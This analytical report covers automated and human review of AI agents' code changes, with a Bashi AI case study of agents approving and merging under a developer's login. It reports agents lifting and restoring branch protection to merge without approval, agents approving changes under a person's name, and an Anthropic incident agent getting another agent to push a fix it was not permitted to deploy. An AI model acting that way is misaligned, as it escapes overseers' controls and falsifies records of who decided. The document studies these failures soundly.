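| | Spelling correction in a help page | Payment retry fix | Update to an outside library |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Files touched** | Help pages | Payments directory | List of libraries the shop uses |
| **Size** | One word | About a dozen lines | One version number |
| **Can the shop undo the harm?** | Yes, by restoring the old page | Only partly, since customers have already paid twice | Depends on what the new version does |
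| **Automated reviewers' findings** | None | None | None |
| **Sensible result** | Merge without a person | Send to a colleague | Examine the new version first |

A rule based on size alone would approve all three. Honeycomb, a company that sells software for monitoring live systems, warns in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* against automatically approving anything under 20 lines. Without good checks behind such a rule, a team can report the same approval rate as a careful team while its system approves changes with little scrutiny. In the shop's case, the retry fix goes to a person because it affects the payments path and a charge is hard to undo, even though the automated reviewers found nothing.

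The library update is harder because it brings in code that the diff doesn't show. Developers often call such updates mechanical because only a version number changes in the diff. If an attacker has taken over the library, the shop will soon be running the attacker's code next to its customers' card details. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, lists poisoned libraries among the main threats the company designs against. Sending the update to a colleague wouldn't help much if she saw only the version number. Someone or something has to examine the new version of the library.

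Even a spelling correction can go wrong. If an agent changes an order's status from "canceled" to "cancelled" and the program that issues refunds still looks for the old spelling, refunds stop. A rule that lets anything labelled as a typo skip review would allow this change, but it would still need review if only the help-page directory were exempt. Listing the places where changes may skip review is safer than listing the places where they may not, because a forgotten directory then gets a reviewer by default. Miro similarly keeps unrated changes visible and doesn't assume they are safe.

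A rule of this kind checks little beyond the current change. It could approve two retry loops a week apart without accounting for the nine attempts they make together.

### What low revert rates can show

At Meta, changes that RADAR cleared had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. As Vaughan points out, RADAR clears only changes it has already rated low-risk, so they should fail less often than others. The figures are good evidence that Meta can sort changes by risk, but they don't show whether a person would have caught some of the remaining faults.

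The same problem affects figures from Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approved 19.2% of its pull requests in April 2026. Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. Honeycomb, which reports these numbers, notes that people may increasingly be left with the harder changes. A fairer test would send a random half of the changes that the rule rated low-risk to human reviewers and compare the two halves.

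Reviewing a sample of changes takes less of people's time than reviewing them all. At Anthropic, people review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes, according to Clinton. New AI reviewers start in a shadow mode, where a person has to approve their comments, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. A sample can also show roughly how high the error rate could be. If 1% of cleared changes contained a fault that a person would spot, a random sample of 300 would turn up about three, with only a 5% chance of finding none. A clean sample of 300 is therefore fair evidence that the rate is below 1%. At a company that merges thousands of changes a day, a rate just below 1% could still mean dozens of faults a day.

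### Monperrus's case for replacing human inspection

In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) describes a "software factory" model in which no person writes or reviews the code and automated checks validate it. Cate adds that most teams are in the harder position of mixing human and machine work.

*The End of Code Review*, by Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, makes the academic case for merging most changes without a person's review. It builds on earlier work and offers no new experiment. A study at Microsoft found that review serves four purposes: catching defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve all four more cheaply than people. Research on human reviewers suggests that they mostly comment on style, small improvements and intent,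 and seldom catch deep errors of logic. An agent can read the whole file, its history and the tests alongside the diff, then fix what it finds and run the tests again. It can also explain the code at any time.

He then argues that requiring people to review agents' code can't last. The code looks plausible and passes its tests, and close review is tiring, so reviewers end up approving it without much thought. The review queue also grows as agents get faster.

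Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. The last step in Monperrus's argument is that this time stays the same while agents leave fewer and fewer faults for a person to find, so at some point review is no longer worth the time. He thinks routine changes have already passed that point.

Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review agents' code, and that people should step in when it reports uncertainty or when a change crosses a risk threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. This is less radical than his title and close to risk-scaled review, but the two still differ on who reviews a change by default. He counts bug fixes and small features as routine, so an agent would review the shop's retry fix unless someone had marked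 payments as high-risk.

His claim about the queue has some support. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study by He, Agarwal and colleagues of a mid-sized software company that told its staff to double their output, which they did. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated reviews came to outnumber human ones. But the company's revert rate held steady, so by that measure the growing load did not visibly lower quality.

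Adding an AI reviewer may not shorten the queue either. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Perhaps the people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it. Monperrus could also answer that the company still had people in the review process, an arrangement he wants to end. The developers preferred other remedies, such as more time for review and having authors check more of their work before they open a pull request.

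The claim that agents can serve every purpose of review is weaker. Monperrus cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports on which the best agents solve over 80% of the tasks. An agent solves a task when its fix passes the project's tests, but a reviewer also has to notice problems that no test covers. And if people are better at spreading knowledge than at finding bugs, as his sources suggest, a team that drops human review could lose that shared knowledge. An explanation on demand informs only those who ask for it. Monperrus grants that informal conversation between colleagues would suffer, and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring.

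### Whether the checks fail together

Machine verification depends on one check catching what another misses. Suppose the coding agent's own tests miss one fault in ten, and a reviewing agent also misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 100 gets past both. But if both agents tend to make the same mistaken assumption, the reviewer might miss six in ten of the faults the tests missed, so six in 100 would get past both.

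Monperrus accepts that a model may fail to notice the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and recommends reviewers built on different models. The AI companies don't always do this. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explained that OpenAI's reviewer and code writer were parts of the same Codex model. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and Claude agents review it. Clinton maintains that these agents don't share blind spots, because each has a narrow task and its own context, but gives no measurements to support this. A fresh context keeps the reviewer from inheriting the author's reasoning, and a narrow task focuses it on one kind of problem, but neither changes the training the agents share.

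The blogger paddo has rough data from five weeks of logs, which contained 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug. One of these bugs counted a refund twice after a payment timeout, much like the shop's double charge, and two other models found it separately.

The count probably exaggerates how much Claude missed. Developers had added commits between some of the reviews, so a few bugs were new, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found more bugs too. Another of paddo's tests gives more direct evidence of shared blind spots, though it involved writing code, not reviewing it. On one task, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them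 every time. On a different task, models from every company failed. Monperrus counts consistency among the advantages of agents, but repeating the review won't catch mistakes an agent makes consistently.

Tests can be more independent than reviewers if they come from outside the coding session. Anthropic tests for rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another's data. The shop could write a rule that one order may never produce two charges and check every payment change against it, including when the payment provider responds late. The agent's misunderstanding of timeouts would then not affect the test. Someone still has to think of the rule, but they only have to do it once.

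Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. Two colleagues who learned the payment system from the same person may share that person's mistakes.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Honeycomb report

Much of the evidence for merging with less human review comes from companies describing their own practice, and these companies have a commercial interest in how that practice looks. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents. Anthropic also launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Honeycomb uses Claude Code heavily and sells the kind of monitoring tools it credits for its results.

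Anthropic (2026) reports merging an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day by September. The later figure may be a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. At either rate, people can't read every line. Clinton says the company reserves human review for regulated or critical code, and that some entire codebases require strict human approval.

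In Claude Code's separate repository, merges more than doubled between June and September while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%, according to Wang. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and it watches reverts and incidents to make sure that saving review time doesn't create repair work. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted a fifth more changes than before.

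Clinton also gives evidence for keeping some people involved. The automated reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service. Separately, an agent that was allowed to diagnose incidents but not deploy fixes asked a second agent, which could write code, to push a fix. Nobody had told the first agent to do this, and a human review gate stopped the change.

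OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog in December 2025 that an AI reviewer checks every internal pull request, because the company can't assume that code-writing systems are correct. In September 2026 Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said on the Pragmatic Engineer podcast that every pull request must also pass an AI security scan and that the system automatically blocks any the scan flags, according to a Chinese report (龙, *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*). An AI that can block a merge adds a check, but these accounts don't establish that OpenAI's engineers can merge without a colleague's approval. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets its AI reviewers approve clean code as well as block changes with serious problems.

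Honeycomb more than doubled its merges while keeping human review, from about 30 on a peak weekday in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. It had no automatic approval, and a person reviews even the changes its in-house agent writes unsupervised. Incidents also rose, to 53 in the second quarter of 2026. That was 2.9 times the 2024 average, while the company's output of pull requests was about 2.5 times the earlier level. Honeycomb reports no spectacular failures caused by AI, but says the extra incidents put real strain on its teams.

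Honeycomb intends to automate some approvals eventually. It first wants written rules that an agent can check changes against, fast tests, and monitoring that traces a live fault back to the pull request that caused it.

### Undoing a bad merge

Supporters of lighter review also argue that a team can tolerate missing more faults if it can limit and reverse the damage. The Claude Code team puts new work behind flags, which let it turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the feature first, then users who have chosen the newest version, and then everyone else. If something breaks, the team turns off the flag or reverts the change.

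Suppose 500 of the shop's payment requests time out each day, and the provider has actually taken the money in 100 of those cases. The retry fix would double-charge about 100 customers a day if it were released to everyone, but only about one a day if it were released to 1% of customers.

However, the shop has to notice that one case before it widens the release. The customer may not complain until a card statement arrives weeks later. An alert that counts charges per order would catch it within minutes, but only if someone has thought of the possibility that the agent overlooked. Reverting the code stops further double charges but doesn't refund the earlier ones, and no revert can recover leaked data. A risk rule should therefore give a lot of weight to whether the team can undo a change's effects and how soon a fault would show.

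### Nobody who understands the code, and nobody to ask

The Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Defenders of merging without review can reply that few engineers ever understood all of a large system, and that reading code is only one way to check it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Willison (2026) also quotes a more worried programmer, Armin Ronacher, who argues that having to read a colleague's code and ask about it was slow, but that some of this slowness was how colleagues came to agree on how a system worked.

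Supporters of automation mostly want to move that conversation elsewhere. Monperrus would protect a system's design through design documents and separate architecture reviews, because reviewers of individual pull requests tend to focus on surface problems. That fits what happened at 37signals, where changes that might each have passed review damaged the system when combined. Sottiaux says people still need to discuss a change's purpose and whether it is worth making, ideally before anyone writes the code. But while a required approval makes a team stop before each merge, nothing makes it hold a design discussion unless a manager protects the time.

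When nobody reviewed a change, an investigator can't ask a reviewer why it seemed safe. Anthropic logs the information and reasoning behind each automated approval. Before expanding automatic approval, Intercom asked its auditors whether the records of an AI-approved change would give them the evidence they expect for a human-approved one. Such a log may preserve more detail than a reviewer's memory. But if the shop's approving agent never considered a late response from the provider, the log will contain nothing about it, and the investigator will have to ask the people who set the risk rule why a payment change didn't need a person's review.

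## How often people review agents' code, and what their review catches

Defenders and critics of human review make different assumptions about how often people read agents' changes and whether they catch enough faults to justify the time. Researchers have measured parts of both claims, mostly with AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Most of these studies use the portion of AIDev that covers fairly popular public repositories from December 2024 to July 2025, so two studies that agree may be based on the same pull requests. The agents in that portion are also well over a year old.

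### What counts as a review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests, including ones that never merged. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other agents, and 16% had a person take part in the review. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, quote the 61% as the share without human review, but that share is 84% once the pull requests reviewed only by agents are included.

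Duma and colleagues counted a review only if someone left a comment. Their figures would therefore omit a colleague who read the shop's retry fix closely and approved it without writing anything, but include one who typed "lgtm" ("looks good to me") without reading it.

The rate was about as low for pull requests that people wrote. In repositories where both agents and people opened pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. Among reviewed pull requests, people were the only reviewers for 25% of those that people wrote and 8% of those that agents wrote. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing check has seen that the check failed but may not have looked at the code.

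### Merges under a person's account

Chung and Hassan drew their 29,585 pull requests from the same collection. They sorted them into six categories by who made the first commit (an agent or a person) and how the pull request ended (merged by a human account, merged by an automated account, or closed without merging).

Automated accounts merged 54 of the pull requests, or 0.24% of those that merged. Agents had started 14 of the 54 and people had started 40. A person had reviewed 33 of the 54 before the automated account merged them. The other 21 had no recorded review. The paper's 0.07% is these 21 as a share of all 29,585 pull requests, merged or not.

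Chung and Hassan treat the 0.07% as an upper limit on merges that an agent decided on by itself, because an ordinary auto-merge setting can leave the same trace. That limit holds only if no agent merged through a developer's login, and the financial technology startup in *Who Approved This?* raises the possibility that some did.

Logins also make it hard to tell who started the work. OpenAI's tools account for 70% of the sample, and Chung and Hassan classify nearly all of those pull requests as started by people. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that Codex commits carry the developer's login and that fewer than 2% show any sign of the agent. The classification may therefore reflect the login on the commits more than who did the work.

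Human accounts made nearly every merge, but most of the pull requests had no recorded human review. A person can merge a pull request without commenting on it or even looking at the diff. About 77% of OpenAI's pull requests merged without entering a review phase, while 90% of Copilot's entered one, though a request for review was enough to count as entering. In the 34 repositories that used both groups of tools, the contrast between the groups partly reversed, so projects' own rules probably explain some of the difference.

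### Whether people are reviewing more or less

The newest public data come from Agarwal and colleagues, who studied practitioners' opinions and also tracked pull requests from a different collection into early 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the steady rate for human-written pull requests.

The study also distinguished independent review from review of any kind. The developer who invoked the agent was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only one in 21.5% of people's pull requests. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the invoking developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Separation of duties requires counting the developer as an author, though the developer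 could still catch an agent's careless mistakes.

Even the figures for human-written code vary widely. Agarwal and colleagues found no human review on about 14% of people's merged pull requests, while Duma and colleagues found none on 69% of people's pull requests, merged or not. Since both figures are for people's code, the gap must come from how the researchers chose repositories and defined a review, so neither figure is a reliable general rate.

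Reviewers may also look less closely as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. With experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. A later analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the rise in approvals remained after controlling for the date and the size of the change, though the approval rate rose for only 65% of reviewers. Reviewers might have grown careless, or they might have learned which tasks an agent handles well and assigned it more of those. Neither analysis measured whether the later reviews missed more faults.

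This doesn't contradict the trend that Agarwal and colleagues found. More changes can get a reviewer while each experienced reviewer examines them less closely.

The best evidence on private code comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues, who studied 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at the company that told its staff to double their output. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the share approved without a comment stayed at around half. Duma and colleagues counted a human review only if it included a comment, and by that measure this company's final rate would be about 21% rather than 68%.

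After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that the company's AI-authored changes were as likely as others to get a human review. These changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. He and colleagues found no extra rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger study, by Zhong and colleagues, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. Extra discussion could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more work.

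### What reviewers notice

Before coding agents arrived, two studies at Microsoft found that few review comments concern defects: Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013) and Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford's *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015). However, *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) found that low participation in review was associated with more defects in three open-source projects.

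These findings can both be true. One comment about a bug that charges customers twice matters more than 50 about variable names, and authors may take more care when they expect someone to review their code. But a component that nobody discusses may also be neglected in other ways, so the link between a lack of discussion and defects doesn't prove that more review would have prevented them.

Reviewers of agents' code may concentrate more on whether it works. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Haider and Zimmermann in which functional correctness was the most common theme of the comments. Bots' comments appear less focused. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 agent pull requests, after checking its answers on 200 comments. Bug fixes accounted for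 14% of the comments, and more than half fell into a catch-all category, mainly remarks about configuration. The more comments bots left on a pull request, the less relevant they were on average.

Counts of review comments don't show how many faults reviewers missed. Measuring that requires code with known faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments of this kind, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. AI reviewers' catch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In all five of its reviews of one function, Claude criticized code other than the faulty part and said the faulty part was correct. Five functions are far too few to estimate a general catch rate, and the experiments didn't test human reviewers.

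### Merge rates by type of reviewer

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared how often agent pull requests were merged after different kinds of review. The merge rate was 68.4% for those reviewed only by people and 45.2% for those reviewed only by review agents. The researchers conclude that review agents shouldn't replace people.

Of the study's 3,109 pull requests, this comparison uses 1,176 reviewed by humans and 281 reviewed only by agents. It leaves out every pull request that a reviewer formally approved or sent back for changes, because none of those reviewed only by agents had received either decision. Some of the remaining pull requests were still open, and the share was twice as high in the agent-reviewed group. Among those that had closed or merged, the merge rate was 76% for the human-reviewed group and 56% for the agent-reviewed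 group.

The "review agents" also included security scanners, one of which commented on 36 of the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that closed without merging. If a scanner comments only when it finds a problem, those 36 closures may have been good decisions. Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame vague, unhelpful comments for the closures, but they measured comment quality only on the 98, so they can't tell whether the comments on merged pull requests were any better.

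People also tend to comment on changes they want. If nobody on a project cares about a pull request, a bot may be its only reviewer before someone closes it. The lack of interest would then explain both why no person reviewed it and why it wasn't merged.

Even if human review did raise the merge rate, that wouldn't mean the review was better. A colleague who spots the double charge and rejects the retry fix has reviewed it well, but lowers the merge rate. Rejection isn't a reliable sign of bad code either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

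In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether merged changes delivered the improvements claimed for them. They collected 1,262 changes from a later AIDev release in which agents tried to make software faster, and re-ran 30 that had been merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the software behaved on inputs that no test covered. Of the 23 rejected changes that ran, six delivered the claimed improvement. The samples are small, and agents wrote most of the test workloads for the rejected changes.

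The project's history with the agent did predict whether a change was merged. The merge rate rose from about a third for agents with little record in a repository to 70% for those with a good one. Maintainers might reasonably trust an agent with a good record, but their decision to merge then reveals little about how closely they checked the new change. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) similarly found, from automated scans of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, that merging was not a reliable sign of code quality.

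### Reverts, security flaws and later repairs

What happens after the merge is a better guide to quality. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests, 33,596 by five agents and the rest by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The paper dates from September 2026, but its pull requests end in July 2025. Projects reverted 11.5% of people's merged changes, about half that share of Codex's, and a somewhat larger share of Devin's. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

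Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests for 30 days and used a language model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether a later fix corrected the original change. In the same repositories and period, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). Both rates were low, at 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people.

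The two studies rank the agents differently.

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days, Kraishan | Fixed within 30 days, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex's merged changes were reverted least often but needed fixes most often. Both rankings could be right, since a project might repair a small fault but revert a change with a large one. The samples also differ, and the fix rate for Claude Code is based on only 63 merges.

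Kraishan's revert measure is rough. It relies on commit messages that announce a revert on the file the pull request changed most, so it can include the reversal of somebody else's change to that file. The human baseline comes from 810 repositories, while many of the Codex changes come from other repositories. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compare more similar groups, so their finding that agents' code needed more repair is stronger than Kraishan's finding.

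Kraishan searched the added code for patterns that suggest security flaws, such as passwords written directly into it. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was almost ten times as long as a person's. A match is only a possible flaw, and a pattern search would miss the shop's double charge.

Both studies measured how agents' code fared under whatever mix of review it received, without comparing changes that people had reviewed with similar changes that no one had reviewed.

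### Why reviewed changes can look worse

Kraishan had review records for 51% of Copilot's pull requests and only 5% of Codex's, and projects reverted Copilot's changes twice as often as Codex's. A likelier explanation than review causing reverts is that developers gave the two agents different work, or checked Codex's changes before opening the pull request, which GitHub doesn't record.

The easy changes are the ones merged without review, and this selection problem also affects the revert rates from Meta and Intercom. Suppose a company merges 800 easy changes, of which 1% contain a fault, and 200 hard ones, of which 10% do. It reviews only the hard changes, and its reviewers catch half the faults in them.

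| | Changes | Faults before review | Faults after merge | Fault rate after merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy, not reviewed** | 800 | 8 | 8 | 1% |
| **Hard, reviewed** | 200 | 20 | 10 | 5% |

The reviewed changes fail five times as often, even though review halved their faults.

Selection can also make review look more effective than it is. A well-run project may both review more and write better tests, and the tests may be the reason it has fewer faults. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whether more review goes with fewer faults depends on how the changes are compared. Across all repositories, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review, which suggests that review prevents faults. But among changes in the same repository, one with ten times as many review comments and similar entries had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, probably because difficult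 changes get more discussion and have more faults.

Adjusting for size and repository helps, but two changes of a dozen lines can carry very different risks, as the retry fix and a help-page correction do. Data on merged code also leave out the defects that review caught and the agent fixed before the merge. If the colleague spots the double charge in time, there will be no later revert or repair to count.

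The steady revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied has a similar limit. They tracked the share of all pull requests that were reverts, but not whether the unreviewed changes were the ones that failed. Unreviewed changes could have become riskier without changing that share much.

### An experiment that would avoid the problem

With random assignment, whether a person reviews a change would not depend on how hard the change is. A company could first exclude changes too dangerous to merge without human review. After each remaining agent pull request passes the automated checks, software would choose at random whether to require human review or let a review agent decide alone.

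The company would then follow every change for 90 days, including those that reviewers rejected. Engineers who didn't know which group a change belonged to would judge whether later faults came from it. The comparison should keep each change in its assigned group even if the reviewer approved it without reading it, because the company needs to know what its rule achieves with the reviewers it has.

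If 4% of changes in the agent-reviewed group later need a fix, the experiment would need about 5,300 changes in each group to show reliably that human review cuts this to 3%, and about 1,100 in each group to show that it halves the rate. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have run the larger version within a few months if enough of its changes qualified.

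Reviewers with half as many changes to read may read them better than they would under a rule requiring review of every change. Assigning whole teams to one rule or the other for several weeks at a time would capture this effect, but it would take more data.

Serious faults are too rare for such a trial to measure well, and no company should let dangerous changes through to count them. A test can use planted faults instead. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes putting known defects into realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers built on the same model as the author, a related model or an independent one. Adding human reviewers would allow a comparison between people and AI. The shop could slip its original retry fix into the review queue, blocked from merging, and see who asks about the late response.

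Neither design would measure what reviewers learn from reading the code. The company could measure that months later by timing engineers as they repair code from both groups.

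## Whether an approval on record shows that a person decided

A coding agent with access to a developer's login can approve changes on GitHub, which records the approvals under the developer's name. Researchers who count human reviews on GitHub generally treat an approval from a person's account as that person's. At Bashi AI, a London startup, agents routinely approved changes this way in the autumn of 2026. *Who Approved This?*, published that October by Adam Manji, the company's technical lead, compares GitHub's records with saved transcripts of his agents' sessions.

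The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main branch. All 263 merges from 3 October to the study's cutoff on 16 October complied, not counting routine library updates by a bot. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he did not record which.

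### Agents working under people's names

Bashi AI's software reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a memo for the analyst who makes the credit decision. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected these documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over customer data. SOC 2 calls for a company to authorise, test and approve changes. It doesn't require a second person to review them, but Bashi AI chose to offer approvals by someone other than the change's author as evidence of its controls.

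The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One coordinated the work and carried out merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and most of the rest worked on particular features or tasks. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used Manji's login, which could also change the repository's protection rules, and the engineers' agents used the engineers' logins.

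The study covers the 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July, when it created the repository, and 16 October. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried a label naming an agent. The other 428 had no label but came from his account, and he included them because his sessions opened nearly all of his pull requests. The surviving transcripts confirm this for 330 of the 342 he could check.

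To find out who had submitted each approval and merge, Manji searched the transcripts for the relevant commands and matched them to events on GitHub. He accepted a match only if a direct command came no more than ten minutes before the event, or a script that waits for tests came no more than four hours before. He checked 30 matches by hand and found one error, a merge he had matched to the wrong agent command. The matches are therefore good evidence that an agent acted, but they don't show whether Manji had told it to.

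### Checking each merge against the rule

Administrators can switch off GitHub's enforcement, so Manji also tested each merge against the rule from the underlying records. His check has four steps:

1. Take the pull request's head revision at the time of the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision, from an account other than the author's, submitted before the merge. It must be that reviewer's latest review, and it must still stand.
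3. Find the runs of the required test on the same revision that started before the merge, and take the latest one. It must have succeeded and finished before the merge.
4. Pass the merge only if it meets both conditions.

GitHub stores each review with its submission time and the hash of the commit it applies to, so a script can carry out the second step. The exact revision matters because someone can add code to a pull request after a reviewer has approved it, which GitHub calls hijacking.

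Two of Bashi AI's merges show how the check works. The first is an ordinary pull request from an engineer's account. The second belongs to a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each merges into the branch of the one below and only the bottom one merges into main. Agents had split a redesign of the product's interface into the stack's eight pull requests. An engineer approved all eight on 14 October, and an agent then began merging them from the top down.

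| | A merge that passes | A merge that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The change** | 922 changed lines, with labels naming an agent | The second pull request from the top of the stack |
| **What last changed the head revision** | A script updated the branch with the latest code from main | The agent merged the top pull request into this one's branch at 17:16:47 |
| **Approval** | On the final revision, before the merge | On the earlier revision, by 17:15 |
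| **Required test on the final revision** | Passed before the merge | Started at 17:27:29 |
| **Merge** | 0.7 minutes after the test passed | 17:16:56 |

The approval of the second pull request fails the check because the head revision changed before the merge and nobody had approved the new one. The engineer may still have read the pull request carefully. The required test also started more than ten minutes after the merge, so although it eventually passed, its result can't have informed the decision to merge.

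Even for the merge that passes, GitHub's records don't include who decided to approve it or who decided to merge it. They give the author's account, the approving account, the approved revision, the test result and the time.

Before 28 September, administrators could merge without approval, and 103 of 391 merges passed the check. Over the next five days, as the team began working under the rule, 41 of 59 passed. From 3 October, every merge into main passed, but only four of the ten merges into other branches did.

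### Seventy-one merges with no known decider

Of the 263 merges into main, 192 relied on an engineer's approval, mostly of pull requests that Manji's sessions had opened. For the other 71, an engineer's account had opened the pull request and Manji's account gave the only valid approval. In 57 of these, the engineer's change also carried an agent label, so one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, yet the record looks like two people checking each other's work. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

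Manji's account approved 86 pull requests between 28 September and the cutoff, again excluding the bot's, and an agent session submitted each approval. Usually the session used a script that approved the pull request only if all its tests had passed on the head revision. The session had first reviewed the code with its own model, so the approval was based on more than the tests. The transcripts don't show whether Manji also read the code.

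We therefore know that an agent session acting through Manji's account executed each approval, but either Manji or the session could have made the decision. Manji says that nobody can establish who decided on the 71 merges, and cautions that this does not mean no person did.

The merge records don't show whether a person decided, either. Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges in this period. Agents issued the merge command or ran a merge script for 262 of them, and turned on auto-merge for 24 more. Another 24 went through one-off scripts that agents had written. Manji found no command for the other seven.

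Chung and Hassan had already pointed out that GitHub's logs record who executed a merge but not who decided on it. In most of the few automated merges they found, a bot had carried out the merge after a person's review, so counting the bot as the decider would have understated human involvement, whereas counting the account holder as the decider at Bashi AI may overstate it. Chung and Hassan expected data on a repository's rules and permissions to help settle such cases, but Manji couldn't settle his own, even though he had access to the settings and transcripts and was one of the two possible deciders.

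The transcripts might show who made a few of the decisions. Manji describes searching them for approval and merge commands, but not for messages in which he told a session to go ahead. Such a message would be good evidence that he made the decision, though it wouldn't show that he had read the change.

This problem can also arise on teams that share logins less freely than Bashi AI did. Farrag and Saber found that Claude Code can post replies in review discussions under the user's GitHub name, with only a label in the text to mark them as the agent's. Cursor's automations run with the credentials of the person who set them up until the team moves them to a shared account.

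### Where the evidence broke down

Agents could switch off the approval rule meant to constrain them, because Manji's login had administrator rights. On 25 September one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with its helpers, and restored it two hours later. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During a security repair that began the next day, scripts turned off enforcement before individual merges and turned it back on straight afterwards.

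Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into main or production broke the company's rule. Thirteen received an approval afterwards and four never did. The company had recorded an emergency change that covered all but one of them, and an auditor may treat a late approval under an emergency procedure differently from a missing one. GitHub shows only the current protection settings, so someone who looked a week later would have found the rule switched on. The gate check catches these merges because their approvals are late or missing, but it can't show how they got through.

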